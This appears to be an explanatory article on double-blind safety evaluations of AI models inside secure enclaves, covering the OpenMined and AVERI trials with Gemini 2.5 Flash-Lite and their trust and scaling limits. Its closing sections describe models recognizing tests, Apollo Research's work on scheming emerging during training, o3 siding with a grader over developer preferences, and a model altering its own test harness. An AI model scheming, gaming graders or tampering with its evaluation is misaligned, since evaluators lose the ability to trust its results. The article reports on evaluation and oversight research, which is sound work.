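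Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, computing the answers and returning them took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial fell short of its main goal of protecting two organizations' actual confidential material. Neither organization had put a real secret at risk, and the researcher who proposed the test could see the model's full design.

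### Gemini and the reserve prompts

In the later trial, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on secret prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed before. The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on Google's cloud with one Nvidia H100 processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the replies. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on the same model to see whether they could elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

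*Double Blind Evals*, the joint report of 27 August 2026, contains no scores from either test, and neither do the accounts by Google DeepMind and OpenMined. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The public therefore learnt that the method was feasible, but not whether Gemini was safe or whether it did worse on unseen prompts than on familiar ones. AVERI could have investigated the second question by running some of AILuminate's public practice prompts in the same enclave and publishing the difference in scores.

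People at AVERI graded the replies afterwards, so the enclave's signature could be used to verify the software that produced the replies but not the grades. The results also wouldn't be directly comparable with official AILuminate grades, because MLCommons uses specialized models to judge replies.

Still, the trial offers a way to test models without using up the reserve prompts. If Google couldn't see these prompts, MLCommons can use them again.

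The trial used a modest model, Flash-Lite, which Google described as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models and had made generally available in July 2025, about a year earlier. Larger models won't fit on a single processor. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 processors like the one in the trial and leave none for computation. The team next wants to link many processors over encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that this creates new ways for secrets to leak, for instance through the timing of messages between processors.

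### Where AVERI had to trust Google

The trial departed from the design in a way that affects its central promise, because it used some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. Google would have had to rewrite too much of Gemini's software to run it entirely on open-source operations. AVERI knowingly accepted the remaining proprietary code. For that code, it had to rely on Google much as it would under a no-logging agreement, although the rest of the enclave's software probably made it harder for data to escape.

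Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys and nobody without those keys can produce an identical copy. Google does publish the source code and the expected values, and someone outside the company has validated the build process.

Google's services also signed the attestation report and verified it. The general argument for enclaves is that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to cheat, and the two have little reason to conspire. Here the cloud provider also owned the model and was the party that shouldn't see the prompts. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation, and neither company had a model or a test in the trial. Google could do something similar, but it would have to put encrypted weights on a competitor's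 machines.

The procedure is also slow. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but doesn't report how long they took. It puts the slowdown in computing at under 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia rather than the trial. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time. An evaluator with a week to test a new model would struggle to complete this process from scratch, though a standing agreement and previously approved code would help.

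Of the report's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, nine list OpenMined (including one who also lists Google), four list AVERI and one lists Singapore's institute. Half the authors therefore work for Google, and the report's main claim is that Google could not see the prompts. Google's large share isn't surprising, since much of the engineering concerned its model and cloud, and the authors are frank about the flaws. The report describes no attempt by an independent team to break in and extract the prompts. Such a test would be worthwhile because researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves, including by manipulating the hardware and by observing side effects of their computations.

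### What an enclave can't fix

An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them. The model can therefore recognize a test, or do well only because it has learnt the style of the public practice prompts.

Bad questions also remain bad. A company that disputes its score still needs either the items or an auditor whom both sides trust.

The developer also needs some detail to fix real failures. AVERI can report that a model gives too much help with one class of weapon, but if it quotes the failed prompts, they are no longer secret. One compromise is to write new examples of the same failure for the developer and keep the originals for the next test. This takes more work, and the new examples must be similar enough to the originals to be useful without revealing what the hidden prompts look like.

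An enclave also does not by itself show that customers use the model tested in it. It can fingerprint the weights, but the company's public service may run a later version or add filters that the test lacked. Users would need a way to match the service to the fingerprint, and the Gemini trial did not include one.

The choice of version also matters during training. Apollo Research argues that a model's tendency to scheme, or deceive its developers in pursuit of its own goals, may appear partway through training and become hard to detect by the end. MINT Research reports that in one scenario from Apollo's tests of OpenAI's o3, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Apollo wants outside evaluators to test several versions during training. Testing them through an API would repeatedly expose the same secret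 prompts to the company while it was still training the model. An enclave would suit this work well if the legal and code reviews didn't have to be repeated for each version.

Tests that need the internet are harder to run inside an enclave, because its protection depends on closing the routes by which data could leave. An agent that searches the web sends out queries that may contain parts of the test question. *Double Blind Evals* suggests that enclaves could still help with dangerous hacking tests, because a model that altered its own harness would change the fingerprint and stop the run. The paper calls this speculation. In its design, however, the enclave measures software as it loads, so it would need further checks to catch changes a model made later.
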